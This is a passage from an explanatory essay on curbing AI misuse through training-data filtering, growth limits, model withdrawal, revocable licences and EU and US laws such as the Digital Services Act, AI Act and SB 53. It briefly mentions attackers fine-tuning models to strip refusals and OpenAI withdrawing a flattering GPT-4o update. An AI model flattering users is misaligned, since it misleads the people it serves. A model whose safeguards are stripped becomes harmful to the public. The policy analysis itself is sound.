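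Developers can also keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material, far more than earlier safeguards could, without noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. An attacker would have to teach such a model the subject instead of just removing its refusals.

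However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also suits narrow subjects, such as virology, better than broad skills. A developer can't leave out everything that would help someone write a persuasive letter, because fraud and honest salesmanship use the same skill.

### After release

The developer of a hosted service can limit how fast it grows. In the earlier example of a product with a potential market of 100 million, 21 million people were using it by day 30. If the developer had accepted at most 50,000 new users a day, it would have had no more than 1.5 million by then. Companies already impose limits when demand exceeds their computing capacity. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily restricted how many pictures people could make with ChatGPT because demand was overloading its chips. Doing the same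 because the effects are uncertain is technically no harder, but the company loses customers, some of whom will go to a competitor or a dubious imitation.

If developers notice misuse, they can also reduce repurposing by limiting how their systems are used, as X did by restricting Grok's picture editing. Monitoring can help them see when to act, but only if somebody checks the results, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face break-in showed.

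Withdrawing a version works if the withdrawal covers every user, as it did when OpenAI removed the flattering GPT-4o update. Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM 2 failed. Microsoft released this open-weight model in April 2024 and quickly deleted it because the team had skipped the required test for toxic output. Gagnon and colleagues report that people had already downloaded the model and shared it again. Microsoft had released it under the Apache licence, which it couldn't revoke.

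Hosting sites can make an unwanted model harder to find by removing it, and many casual users won't search for long. Removal works better when the large hosts act together, because enthusiasts can copy a model from one site to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people. Two months later 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

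Gagnon and colleagues propose a new kind of licence that would let a developer add restrictions, require users to switch to a newer version, or end permission to use the model. To prevent abuse, the developer would have to act in good faith to avoid harm or liability, apply the change to everyone in the same position, and give people time to comply (30 days in one example). It couldn't use the power to start charging for a free model or to punish a competitor. Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on notice of the change.

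Such a licence would probably work on companies that check their software for legal problems, but it would have done little to stop DeepNude's anonymous imitators. Gagnon and colleagues accept that notices in licence files alone are unlikely to reach every later user. Laufer and colleagues support this with their finding that many derivatives carry a different licence from their parent models. The uncertainty could also deter honest users. A hospital may hesitate to build on a model that its developer can withdraw at a month's notice, even though a withdrawal might one day protect its patients.

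### Laws that depend on reach

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the EU's population. Every year, they must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and pay for independent audits. The duties begin four months after the European Commission notifies a service of its designation.

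The law predates the boom in chatbots and doesn't mention them. A chatbot that composes its own answers isn't obviously a platform for other people's content, but its search feature looks much like a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 11.2 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. The average rose from a quarter of the threshold to well over twice that threshold in less than a year. At the end of 2025 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. The Commission could act under this law at once when people began misusing Grok on X because X was already designated.

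*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but that other conditions can be enough. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission may consider when it designates a model below that limit, including the number of registered end users. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered businesses there have access to it.

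The test based on computing can apply before anyone uses a model, because the developer already knows how much computing it has used. But it would miss a small, cheap model that becomes very popular, such as Stable Diffusion. The tests based on users could catch such a model, but only after it has spread, and people can download a file without registering. Counting registered users therefore works best for hosted models, whose developers already have the most control.

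Reporting rules are meant to ensure that authorities learn of serious incidents quickly. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code accompanying the law gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. The Act's reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

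California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. But it treats a theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and by then the weights could have been circulating for months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

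### A project that grows within days

These laws would have done little about OpenClaw in its first weeks.

| Rule | What triggers it | Why it would have missed OpenClaw in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, strictest duties | 45 million monthly users in the EU | OpenClaw had far fewer users and ran on their own computers |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Training computation, or a Commission decision | OpenClaw used other companies' models and had none of its own |
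| California's SB 53 | Training computation | The same |

Even a service that met the first definition would not face the strictest duties for months. If it went from zero to 60 million EU users overnight and kept them all, its six-month average would take four and a half months to reach 45 million. With the four months' notice, the strictest duties would begin after eight and a half months at the earliest.

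Duties that depend on a project's size take effect too late for a hobby project that grows this fast, but imposing them on every project from the start would be worse. Steinberger could hardly have paid for annual audits, and most releases never attract enough users to justify one. It makes more sense to ask small developers for cheap precautions that don't require predicting whether a project will succeed, such as accepting connections only from the same computer by default and publishing an address for security reports.

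The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a partial step in this direction. From September 2026, makers of commercial software must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, regardless of how many customers they have. Organisations that support open source software for commercial use have lighter duties, and hobbyists who earn nothing from a project are mostly exempt. The law could therefore apply to a foundation like OpenClaw's if it falls under EU jurisdiction, but probably not to a lone programmer during the first surge in use.

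Larger companies are better placed to respond in that period. GitHub can see when a project gains 17,000 stars in a day, and a company that sells access to a model can see when a new program suddenly starts sending it many requests. Either could offer the developer security help, warn users or slow the traffic within days. Anthropic's lawyers noticed the name Clawdbot within about two months of the first version, so a large company was paying attention before the project's fastest growth. But when a user runs both the agent and an open-weight model at home, no one else can count or slow the requests.
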